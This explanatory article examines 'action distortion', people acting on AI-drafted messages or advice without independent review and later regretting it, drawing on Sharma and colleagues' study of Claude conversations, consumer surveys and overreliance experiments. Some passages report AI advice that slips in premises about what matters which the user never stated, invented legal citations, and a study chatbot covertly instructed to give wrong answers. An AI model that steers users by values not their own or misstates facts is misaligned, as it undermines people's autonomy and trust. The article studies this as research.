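# Action distortion: acting on AI recommendations without independent review

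## What counts as action distortion?

Action distortion means acting, or having an AI act for you, in a way that does not express your own values. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to write a message to an ex-partner, send the draft unchanged and regret it at once. The term comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In one cluster of about fifty conversations, people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and then told Claude things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". These quotations are illustrative, because software grouped and summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy.

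### The three-part definition

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know when using an AI leaves people less in charge of their own lives, a condition they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that they believe false things about the world, make value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. An act still counts as the person's own if the AI carries it out for them. The authors call the condition "situational" because people's circumstances differ so much. A prisoner has far fewer options than a millionaire, but either can understand or misunderstand their position, and either can act on their own values or fail to.

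The framework's example is a local development project that would clear a forest. A resident is deciding whether to support it and talks to an AI. If the resident comes away believing that the site is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there, that false belief is reality distortion. If the resident has the facts right but, under pressure they did not notice, starts to hold that economic need should override protecting the forest, a view they would not have reached by their own judgment, that is value judgment distortion. Both cases work equally well in the other direction, so the framework is neutral about the forest. In a third case, the resident knows what the forest is and wants to protect it, but has no time and asks the AI to draft a public comment. The comment is submitted and does not state the resident's position. This is action distortion, because the resident's beliefs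 are accurate and their values are intact, but the action does not reflect them.

Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences, and they hold that each person has to discover these for themselves. On this account, an assistant that replaced a user's values with better ones would still disempower the user. The standard is demanding because only that person can say with much authority whether an act met it.

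Deference is not in itself action distortion. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to give up authority in a relationship. Deference is a concern when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or acts that go against the person's own values. Changed behaviour is not enough either, since most technology exists to change what people do. Sharma and colleagues also exclude most lost skills. In their view, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost an ability but no significant power. The exception is skills that people need in order to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them, or act on it.

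That exception may be larger than the GPS example suggests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) worry that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, could weaken critical reasoning, writing and judgment together. These are hard to separate from the skills in the exception. An act can also be distorted while every skill behind it survives, as in the forest example, where the resident could have written the comment alone.

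### Potential and actualized distortion

Researchers cannot directly observe from a transcript whether an action went against a person's values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure action distortion potential, which is how far a person hands value-laden decisions or actions to the AI in a conversation, whether or not any harm followed. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who both controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. Every consultation has the potential to disempower the patient, but whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest.

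A conversation shows actualized action distortion if the person did something specific because of the AI's guidance and expresses regret, resentment or a recognition that the act did not reflect their own judgment or values. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" links the act to the AI, but "I made a terrible decision last week" does not. Statements of intention do not count, and cases with unclear evidence are rated "unknown". Regret about using the AI at all can also qualify, as when a user keeps coming back for decisions despite not wanting to.

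For potential there are four levels of severity. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned them by following a written classification schema.

| Level | What the rating depends on | Example from the schema |
|---|---|---|
| None | The person makes the value-laden choices; the AI helps them think, or does technical work | A user unsure about a job offer gets questions back about what matters most to them, and reaches their own conclusion |
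| Mild | The person wants direction on small matters but keeps the final say | A user asks whether to send an email now or wait until the next morning |
| Moderate | The person repeatedly asks what to do and gets a specific answer, or the AI writes something personal with little input | Over 12 messages about a relationship, a user asks whether to text, what to say and how long to wait |
| Severe | The person hands over major decisions across areas of life, or cannot manage basic ones alone | Over more than 60 messages, the AI writes a user's dating profiles and messages, scripts vulnerable moments and predicts how women will react |

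The message counts are only illustrative. Higher stakes, more frequent requests and more commanding language from the AI raise a rating, and a user arguing back lowers it. On a set of conversations that humans also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The message to the ex-partner would probably rate as moderate even as a single request, because it is a personal communication that the AI wrote more or less alone. The rating would be the same even if the sender had been very happy with the message.

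The schema limits action distortion to "value-laden" matters, which cover substantial ethical, moral or political judgments, matters of identity, relationships and self-expression, major life decisions, and choices among competing priorities. This excludes purely technical delegation, so a programmer who has an AI debug code scores "none". It also excludes most homework. Submitting an AI-written midterm for a science class is cheating but doesn't count as action distortion, while doing the same in an ethics class scores "mild" because the topic calls for moral judgment. The schema is not entirely consistent, since one of its "moderate" examples is a 3,800-word case study that an AI wrote for a student, with no sign that the subject was value-laden.

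Factual inaccuracies also don't count as action distortion, and this exclusion has the largest practical effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief without knowing that an AI had invented six of the cases in it. The lawyers acted on a false belief about which cases existed, and Sharma and colleagues' screening instructions put invented citations under reality distortion. The filing arguably also went against the lawyers' values, since they presumably did not want to mislead a judge, but Sharma and colleagues specify that regret over a factual error does not make a distortion actualized. The exclusion is sensible for a study of autonomy, because otherwise nearly every mistake would count as a betrayal of one's values, but it is less helpful to someone trying to avoid filing such a brief.

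### The wider sense

From that person's point of view, the brief and the message to the ex-partner are much alike. In each case someone put their own name to what an AI had written and sent it where it could do damage. A wider sense of action distortion than Sharma and colleagues use covers both. It has four conditions: the act is consequential, it came from an AI recommendation, nobody independently reviewed it, and the person later regrets it.

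"Consequential" has no exact threshold, but the schema's list of high-stakes matters is a fair guide: medical treatment, child safety, legal jeopardy, and financial decisions involving more than $10,000 or a fifth of someone's assets. The schema places romantic decisions only in the middle, but they can also be consequential, as when a text message ends a marriage. A recommendation can be advice or a draft, as long as it led to the action. It isn't action distortion if someone had already decided to commit fraud and used an AI to type up the paperwork.

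Independent review is a check made before acting, either by a person or against a source that does not depend on the AI output under review. Examples include looking up a citation in a legal database and showing a message to a friend who knows both people. Asking the same assistant in the same conversation whether it is sure does not count, since the answer may repeat the same mistake. Users can review the output themselves if they have something other than the draft to judge it by, such as a note they wrote beforehand about what they wanted to say. An action taken without any such check is an unreviewed action. Many unreviewed actions turn out fine, and they count as action distortion in the wider sense only if regret follows, though how much that regret proves about the advice is a separate question.

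The wider sense is wider only in the kinds of error it includes. Suppose the person with the ex-partner had shown the draft to a friend, sent it anyway, and then felt that somebody else had written it. That would fit the narrow sense but not the wider one, because a friend had reviewed the draft, even though the review did not help.

Reviews can fail in this way because they have two different kinds of error to catch. The brief was wrong about the world. Anyone with access to the case law could have discovered that six cases did not exist, without knowing anything about the lawyers or their aims. The comment on the forest might contain no false sentence and still misstate what the resident wanted to say. To catch that, a reviewer has to compare the draft with the resident's aims, which often only the resident knows. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that misplaced reliance is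 harder to detect, and may matter more, in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

A single document can have both faults. In its account of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a cover letter that stresses qualifications the applicant is not fully confident in and leaves out the applicant's actual motives. A former colleague could question the qualifications, but almost nobody except the applicant, who sent the letter as written, would notice that the motives were missing.

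A mismatch between advice and a person's aims can start very small. The schema contrasts two versions of the same career advice. In one, the AI recommends a job because the user said they value stability. In the other, it recommends the job because the pay is higher, though the user never said money came first. Even if the salary figure is correct, the second version relies on a premise about what matters that did not come from the user. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the same thing on a larger scale: language models carry preferences, formed by training and companies' design decisions, about what makes a good outcome, and people who treat the output as neutral information may adopt those preferences without knowing it. The paper also acknowledges that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional, so advice that reflects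 somebody else's values may still be worth having.

### Overreliance and automation bias

Most experiments on how people use AI advice measure overreliance, not action distortion in either sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add a second form, delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable, and stress that overreliance is a behavior, not an attitude. For example, a person with a deadline in an hour may use a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it.

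The opposite error is underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, such as ignoring a sound warning about a drug interaction. It gets less attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that it can do as much harm, and any remedy that simply makes people more suspicious risks causing it.

These terms depend on there being a right answer, so they fit action distortion only loosely. The lawyers plainly overrelied. It is harder to say whether the person with the ex-partner did, because it is unclear what a correct message would have been. Only the second form, undesirable delegation, seems to fit that case. A person can also accept everything an AI produces without ever overrelying, if the AI happens to be right each time. Raees and Papangelis do not count that as appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying and has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad.

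Automation bias is one explanation for why people overrely. The idea took shape in the 1990s in research on automated aids, much of it in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that gave them chances to make two kinds of error. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, the pilot wrongly follows what the aid indicates. They proposed that both errors come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means relying on the cues instead of looking for oneself. Filing the brief was a commission error. A litigant who missed a deadline because the chatbot never mentioned one would have made an omission error, and would have had no suspicious sentence to check.

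The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias in people who make decisions with AI, including in medical diagnosis. Its strength and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

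## How often do people act on AI advice unchecked and regret it?

Sharma and colleagues searched transcripts for people who had acted on Claude's guidance and then said they regretted it, and found about one such conversation in 5,500. In polls, about one UK adult in ten recalls wrong chatbot advice that caused a real problem. The two results seem very different mainly because the first is a rate per conversation and the second is a rate per person. Neither exactly measures action distortion in the wider sense, because the transcript ratings do not cover whether anyone reviewed the advice, and pollsters asked about harm rather than regret.

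### Counting regret in transcripts

Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Running a large model on all of them would have been expensive, so they first screened them with a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. It removed coding help, factual questions and other clearly instrumental uses, as well as conversations in which the user had malicious aims. They told it to keep any conversation it was unsure about. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

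Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation for the potential for all three kinds of distortion, and for four conditions, such as a user's vulnerability, that might make distortion more likely. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. In the last stage, software grouped short descriptions of the conversations by meaning, which produced the cluster of about fifty regretted messages to partners and relatives.

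The table gives the rates for action distortion, with the number of conversations each implies.

| Rating | Share of all conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mild potential | 1 in 47 | 31,900 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 113 | 13,000 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |
| Actualized | 1 in 5,500 (0.018%) | 270 |

About 3% of conversations had at least mild action distortion potential. According to Anthropic, this was the most common of the three kinds of potential at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. Severe reality distortion potential, by comparison, appeared in 1 in 1,300 conversations. It seems that many people let AI write a message or make a single decision for them, but very few let it make most of their decisions. Moderate and severe cases were most often about personal relationships, followed by careers and money.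 Legal, medical and academic matters came up less often.

The 95% confidence interval for actualized action distortion is 0.016% to 0.021%, or roughly 240 to 315 conversations. The 270 actualized cases are about 2% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential. Users in the other 98% were not necessarily content, because many conversations end before the person has done anything, and the 270 excludes unclear cases.

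The average also hides large differences between topics. Software development came up in about 40% of conversations and had almost no potential for distortion of any kind, which lowers the average. Actualized distortion occurred in about 0.65% of conversations about society and culture, 0.57% of those about relationships and lifestyle (one in 175), 0.34% of those about healthcare and wellness, and under about 0.1% of those about any other topic. These topic figures combine distorted actions with distorted beliefs, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.018%.

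Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for the largest chatbot services. At that volume, even a 0.018% rate would mean 18,000 conversations a day in which the user did something they regretted.

The study gives only a rough ceiling for the wider sense of action distortion, which includes regret over factual mistakes. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Adding these to the 270 gives 0.066%, or one in 1,500. The true figure for detected cases must be well below that, because many of the 720 users had only adopted a false belief, and most of those who acted on one still believed it and expressed no regret. But the screening step removed purely technical conversations, so someone who lost a year of photographs to a bad command would not appear in either count.

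### How accurate is the count?

In a small test of Opus's severity ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus matched only 74% of them exactly, and was one level off on most of the rest. Action distortion potential was one of the harder scales to match exactly.

Errors of one level can change the rates considerably because the levels differ so much in size. If a tenth of the conversations Opus called mild were really moderate, the moderate group would gain about 3,200 conversations and become a quarter larger. The severe rate is even more sensitive to errors, since mistaking one conversation in 6,000 for a severe one would be enough to produce the entire severe count. The 50 test conversations deliberately included many severe ones, so they show whether Opus recognises severe cases but can't show how often it would mistake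 an ordinary conversation for a severe one.

The classifier for actualized distortion was tested less thoroughly. Sharma and colleagues adjusted its instructions until its verdicts agreed with their own on a handful of real cases. They argue that if it were prone to false alarms, it would have produced many spurious detections in the larger dataset from which those cases came. This is somewhat reassuring, but even a low rate of false alarms could distort a count of 270. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,172 moderate and severe conversations, about 130 of the 270 cases would be spurious, and agreement on a handful of true cases can't rule out that error rate. The group of regretted messages suggests that a good number of the cases are real, but Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that group summaries did not always match the underlying transcripts.

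Other errors lower the count. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, the screening model discarded 11.7% of the conversations that the full ratings would have classed as moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. If it discarded regretted acts at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the count from 270 to about 305.

Many more cases are probably lost because regret is counted only if the person acts, finds out that the act was wrong for them, returns to the same conversation, says so, and connects it to the AI. Someone who sends a message and gets a furious reply five minutes later may well do all of this. But someone who resigns from a job and decides months later that it was a mistake has probably started hundreds of new conversations since then, and may prefer to complain to a friend. Transcripts should therefore over-represent acts with fast and obvious consequences,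 which may partly explain why messages are so common among the detected cases.

For these reasons the authors call their estimate a likely lower bound. That seems right, since regrets that users never voiced probably far outnumber false alarms, although the transcripts don't show by how much. The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the classifier were wrong half the time. Some of the 270 users may have regretted only their reliance on the AI, and not anything they had sent or decided, which would make the estimate slightly too high.

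These findings cover one company's assistant during one week shortly before Christmas, when family messages may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues presented the study at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and published their prompts and rating schemas so others can apply them to different assistants. They expect the rates to vary substantially between providers because models behave differently and attract different users. Anthropic sells the product under study, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations, so a comparison using another company's logs would be more informative than a larger sample of Claude's.

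### Is it becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that people had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps longer. They classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with the same number from each month except the last, which was incomplete.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential of any kind rose over the period, most sharply from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Actualized action distortion rose gradually from a low level. Actualized reality distortion jumped to about 1% of rated conversations by August 2025, then partly declined.

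The increase has several possible explanations. Personal topics became more common in the rated conversations and software development became less common, which would raise the average even if nothing else changed. This can't fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within the six riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase built up over months, and a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. People may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Signs of vulnerability increased more than any other condition tracked, and it seems unlikely that users' lives became that much harder within a year.

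The explanation hardest to exclude is a change in who rates conversations. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain that an answer didn't work, so a growing share of ratings comes from other kinds of conversation. The overall share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which is consistent with fewer complaints about basic failures. This change could happen within topics as easily as between them, so the check on the six riskiest topics doesn't rule it out.

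Rated conversations are also an unusual sample. In its trial, the screening model kept about 22% of them, three times the share it kept in ordinary traffic. The increase among rated conversations is clear enough, but it is weak evidence about conversations in general, and the data end in November 2025.

### What people report in surveys

Surveys can capture regrets that people never mention to a chatbot, but companies with something to sell paid for most of the surveys that ask about unchecked advice. Uswitch, a British comparison and switching service, had the polling firm Opinium question 2,000 UK adults online in July 2026, and its announcement ends by sending readers to its own website for expert advice. *AI chatbots* (2026), from F-Secure, which sells cyber security products, reports on 1,500 consumers surveyed in April 2026, half in the US and half in the UK. An earlier F-Secure press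 release about different research, *Consumers Don’t Fully Trust AI* (2026), calls people's wariness of AI "a clear opportunity for digital service providers".

Pearl.com has the most direct interest in the results, because it sells AI answers that human experts have checked. Its marketing includes the line "AI can guess. Pearl validates." Its poll covered 2,000 US adults in 2025, according to Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), a news item for accountants, reports the results. Pearl's interest doesn't make the numbers false, but it gives the company little reason to ask how often people did well without a second opinion.

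| Survey | Acting without a check | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Uswitch: 2,000 UK adults | 18% of all adults have acted on personal advice from a chatbot without checking with anyone else | 23% of the 837 who had asked AI for advice, or about 10% of all adults, had a real problem because the advice was wrong |
| F-Secure: roughly 1,100 AI users in the US and UK | 30.9% have relied on an answer without checking it; 25.2% have followed AI advice on a major decision | No figure |
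| Pearl.com, as reported by the Ohio Society of CPAs: US adults | 29% rarely double-check AI advice | 19% lost $100 or more by following AI financial advice |

Uswitch's figures are the easiest to interpret because it publishes its questions. Opinium asked whether people had ever acted on personal advice from a chatbot "without checking it with anyone else first". Someone who checked the advice only on a health service website would have to answer yes, even though they had reviewed it independently. The 18% of UK adults who said yes is therefore probably higher than the share who acted without any independent review. Still, it is about two in five of the 43% who have asked a chatbot for personal advice. The figure was 40% of all adults under 30, including those who had never asked for such advice.

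Opinium asked people who had turned to AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes and another 13% were not sure. The announcement describes the 23% as a share of "AI users", which is a larger group than the one Opinium asked. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by a financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). Only about 48 people reported a financial loss, and Uswitch extrapolates from them to 1.3 million.

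It is unclear how far the two answers overlap. Someone can act on AI advice unchecked and be happy with the result, or check with a friend, get the same bad advice and lose money. Without a breakdown of one answer by the other, the share of UK adults who have acted unchecked and come to harm could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

The F-Secure results have the same gap. A quarter of users have followed AI advice on a major decision and nearly a third have relied on an answer without checking it, but the second group may have had minor matters in mind, such as recipes. Some of those who say they check have not done an independent review either, because 35.3% of users have used AI to fact-check AI. The company also reports that 35.5% of people rarely or never check, but it describes this figure once as referring to chatbot answers generally and once as referring to answers that sound confident,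 which could easily be different habits.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can have large effects on the answers. In an April 2026 survey of 2,127 US adults by Clear Spark Digital (2026), 78.5% said they had made a real-life decision based on information from an AI tool, three times the share of F-Secure's users who had followed AI advice on a major decision. Real-life decisions include choosing a restaurant, so a figure like this is very weak evidence of how often people act on AI advice when the consequences are serious.

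A more basic problem with the Pearl.com poll is that its loss figure could refer to either of two groups. The poll found that 20% of people had acted on AI financial advice and that 19% had lost $100 or more by following it. If both are shares of all respondents, 95% of those who acted on the advice lost that much, which is hardly believable. If the 19% is a share of those who acted, fewer than 4% of respondents did. Press accounts don't settle this. Kessel's *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost* (2025) applies the 19% to people who took the advice in its headline but to "Americans" in its text, while FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren’t Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025) applies it to respondents generally. Trade coverage such as Financial Planning's *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance* has since repeated both figures side by side.

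The poll's medical figures also look odd. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs, 22% had followed AI medical advice that later proved wrong, but only 21% had made a medical or veterinary decision based on AI advice. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and nobody asked how they had lost the money, so losses on shares that fell with the rest of the market could count. The 19% figure is therefore too uncertain to use as an estimate.

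Asking only about harm also gives a lopsided picture. In a Harris Poll survey for NerdWallet, a personal finance website that competes with chatbots, 29% said AI financial advice had hurt their finances and 39% said it had helped. Only 496 respondents had used a chatbot for personal finance questions, so the margins of error are wide.

The best survey evidence comes from health, where the sponsor does not sell a rival to chatbots. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults that Gallup and West Health, a nonprofit healthcare group, ran between October and December 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said the advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in that time. This question is easier to answer accurately than most because it is about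 a specific act in a short period.

Raynes and Maese's projection that 14 million US adults skipped a visit is less convincing. They report that 25% of Americans have used AI for health information or advice. That is about 66 million of roughly 265 million adults, and 14% of 66 million is about nine million. The 25% looks sound, since polls by the research organisations KFF and the Pew Research Center, both cited by PBS, put the share at about three in ten and two in ten respectively.

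Some of the skipped visits would have been a waste of time, so they can't all be counted as regrets. Of the people who had used AI for health information, 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. The survey also found that 11% of recent users had received advice they believed was unsafe. That figure measures how often people notice bad advice, and for anyone who noticed before acting, some kind of review worked.

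### From conversations to people

Comparing the transcripts with the surveys requires converting the risk per conversation into a risk per person. If a person has *n* conversations in a year, and each has the same chance *p* of containing a detected case of actualized action distortion, the chance of at least one detected case that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.00018 and *n* = 500, or about ten conversations a week, about 8.6% of users would be affected each year. The study's confidence interval would make this 8% to 10%. Changing the assumed 500 conversations a year has a much larger effect. The share falls to 1.8% at 100 conversations and rises to 30% at 2,000.

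The assumption of equal risk is clearly wrong. A programmer might have 500 conversations about code with almost no chance of regretting any of them in this sense, while someone going through a separation might ask mostly about that. Sharma and colleagues also found that people who delegate their decisions tend to return for instructions at each new step, and that actualized distortion is more common under some conditions, such as when the user sees the AI as an authority. Both patterns should concentrate cases among the same people.

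At a rate of 0.018%, 1,000 users with 500 conversations each would have 90 cases a year between them. The number of people affected depends on who is at risk.

| Who is at risk | People affected in a year, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 users equally | 86 |
| 100 users equally, the rest not at all | 59 |
| 20 users equally, the rest not at all | 20 |

In the last row, only 2% of users are affected, but each of them has four or five regretted acts a year. The same number of conversations could therefore reflect a mild risk that nearly everyone shares or a serious risk for a few people. The researchers sampled conversations rather than users, so their data can't be used to determine which is the case. The 9% is best read as close to the maximum share of people that the detected cases could represent at that level of use.

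Undetected cases would raise the estimate. If people tell the chatbot about only one regret in five, the 1,000 users have 450 cases a year, and an even spread would affect 36% of them. There is no evidence for the one-in-five figure, but the example shows that the unknown share of unvoiced regret matters as much as anything the researchers measured.

The 9% of users estimated here is close to the 10% of UK adults in the Uswitch survey who had a real problem because of wrong advice, but only by coincidence. The 10% is a share of all adults, including those who have never used a chatbot, and covers any problems from wrong advice that people remember from all their years of using any chatbot. The 9% covers one year of using one assistant, assumes an invented level of use, and excludes regret over factual errors. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across many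 conversations. A monthly survey of the same few thousand people would replace most of the guesses in this calculation if it asked what they had done on an AI's advice, whether they had checked it first and whether they would do it again.

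## Why do people act without checking?

In experiments, people follow most of the advice an AI gives them, including most of its wrong answers. The most likely reasons are that AI answers read well, take far less effort to get than to check, and come from a source that many people already trust. Skipping the check can also be reasonable, because much AI advice is good and someone who follows good advice unchecked loses nothing. Researchers know much more about how often people follow AI advice than about why, because they have rarely recorded whether anyone checked it first.

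### A trial of everyday advice

The best evidence from people's own lives is a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults who broadly matched the national population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered 16 questions about it, and was then randomly assigned to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, at the time one of the most widely used chatbot models. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, and the control group discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

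Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers varied the chatbot's information and instructions across eight groups. Giving it the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to be more specific or to emphasize safety more made no reliable difference. The effect of personal details is small, but this chatbot had only what the person had just typed into a form. An assistant with access to hundreds of past conversations might have a larger effect.

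The 16-point gap between the groups means that people followed a chatbot's advice about their problems more often than its advice about their hobbies. The hobby group also received advice, because a chatbot still makes suggestions when it discusses a hobby. Nobody in the trial got advice from a friend or a professional, so the trial can't show whether people follow AI more readily than they follow other people.

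Luettgau and colleagues had an AI model rate the stakes of each recommended action by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the stakes did not reliably predict whether they followed it. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. The researchers conclude that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

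That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers did not assign the stakes at random, and most participants raised fairly minor issues. Following serious advice can also be right, since people should follow advice to see a doctor about chest pain at least as often as a much less consequential tip about sleep. To show that people are too trusting when the stakes are high, the trial would have needed bad advice, but the researchers had another AI model screen every reply and replace any that it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

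The trial also relied on people's own reports, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. It used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which is far behind current models. Most importantly here, the researchers did not measure whether participants had checked the advice before acting. Someone who discussed it with their partner for a week counts the same as someone who acted on it that evening. So at most 75.6% of these people acted without checking, and the true share could be much lower.

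Following the advice seems to have done little harm or good. After two to three weeks, people who had discussed a personal problem reported about the same well-being as those who had discussed a hobby.

### What people do with wrong answers

Laboratory experiments can test the effect of bad advice, which the trial left out. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always say they didn't know. Some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

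In one of the first two experiments, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. In the other, it fell from 36% to 6%. The later experiments added financial incentives, and some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
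|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat, money and a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, money and a reminder at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

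Across the conditions that offered no money, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have got at least as many right as without it, so some must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the only experiment that measured it.

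People earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made money on average only if their chance of being right was above one half. In the first experiment with money, people without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question and people with AI lost about 6.4 cents. Both groups would have done better by answering nothing. But people with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, and if that had been accurate, answering would have made them money. They seem to have acted reasonably given their confidence, but to have greatly overestimated their chance of being right.

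Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. The tool was unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing that. Several newer models that the researchers tried got many of the same questions right, so trusting a chatbot about films may have been a fair guess from past experience. The researchers say it is still untested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct. If they do, that would often be harmless, because people would be replacing "I don't know" with answers that are probably right.

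Outside the laboratory, the equivalent of answering "I don't know" is often to wait. Someone who is unsure what to say to an ex-partner may send nothing, but once an AI has written a message, sending it is the easiest next step. The results for automatic advice suggest that this could happen even to people who never asked for a suggestion. This is an extrapolation from film trivia, though, and people may feel much more strongly about a personal message than about a trivia answer.

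The other main set of experiments, from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), concerns "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own thinking. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others.

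In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65.3% in a group without AI, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Across all three experiments, people who received a wrong answer from the chatbot adopted it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

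These rates overstate how much the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones they were already inclined to give. Participants in the first experiment who had no AI got 45.8% of the questions right. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it followed it 79.8% of the time, so they were right at most 20.2% of the time. If they would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI, the chatbot led them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one in about a quarter of cases. In roughly half, it confirmed a mistake they would have made anyway.

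The researchers also infer "surrender" from participants' final answers. Someone who worked through the problem and was persuaded by the chatbot's explanation would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the question. The experiments are strong evidence that people often miss an AI's mistakes, but weaker evidence that they don't check for them.

### Fluent answers

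People may act without checking because they treat well-written text as a sign of accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw a neutral or persuasive explanation of it. Those who saw only the prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so they didn't make participants' decisions more accurate.

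Even when people do check an AI's answer, an explanation can make the check less effective. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people different tools for verifying an AI's answers against a document. Compared with people who had only the document, those who also got an AI-written explanation trusted the answers more and missed errors.

Longer text is not necessarily more convincing. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge 15 AI-written solutions to reasoning problems. In seven of them, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. They estimated that people caught the error 25% of the time in short solutions, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. But there were only two or three faulty solutions of each length, so people may have caught more errors in the medium ones just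 because those problems were easier.

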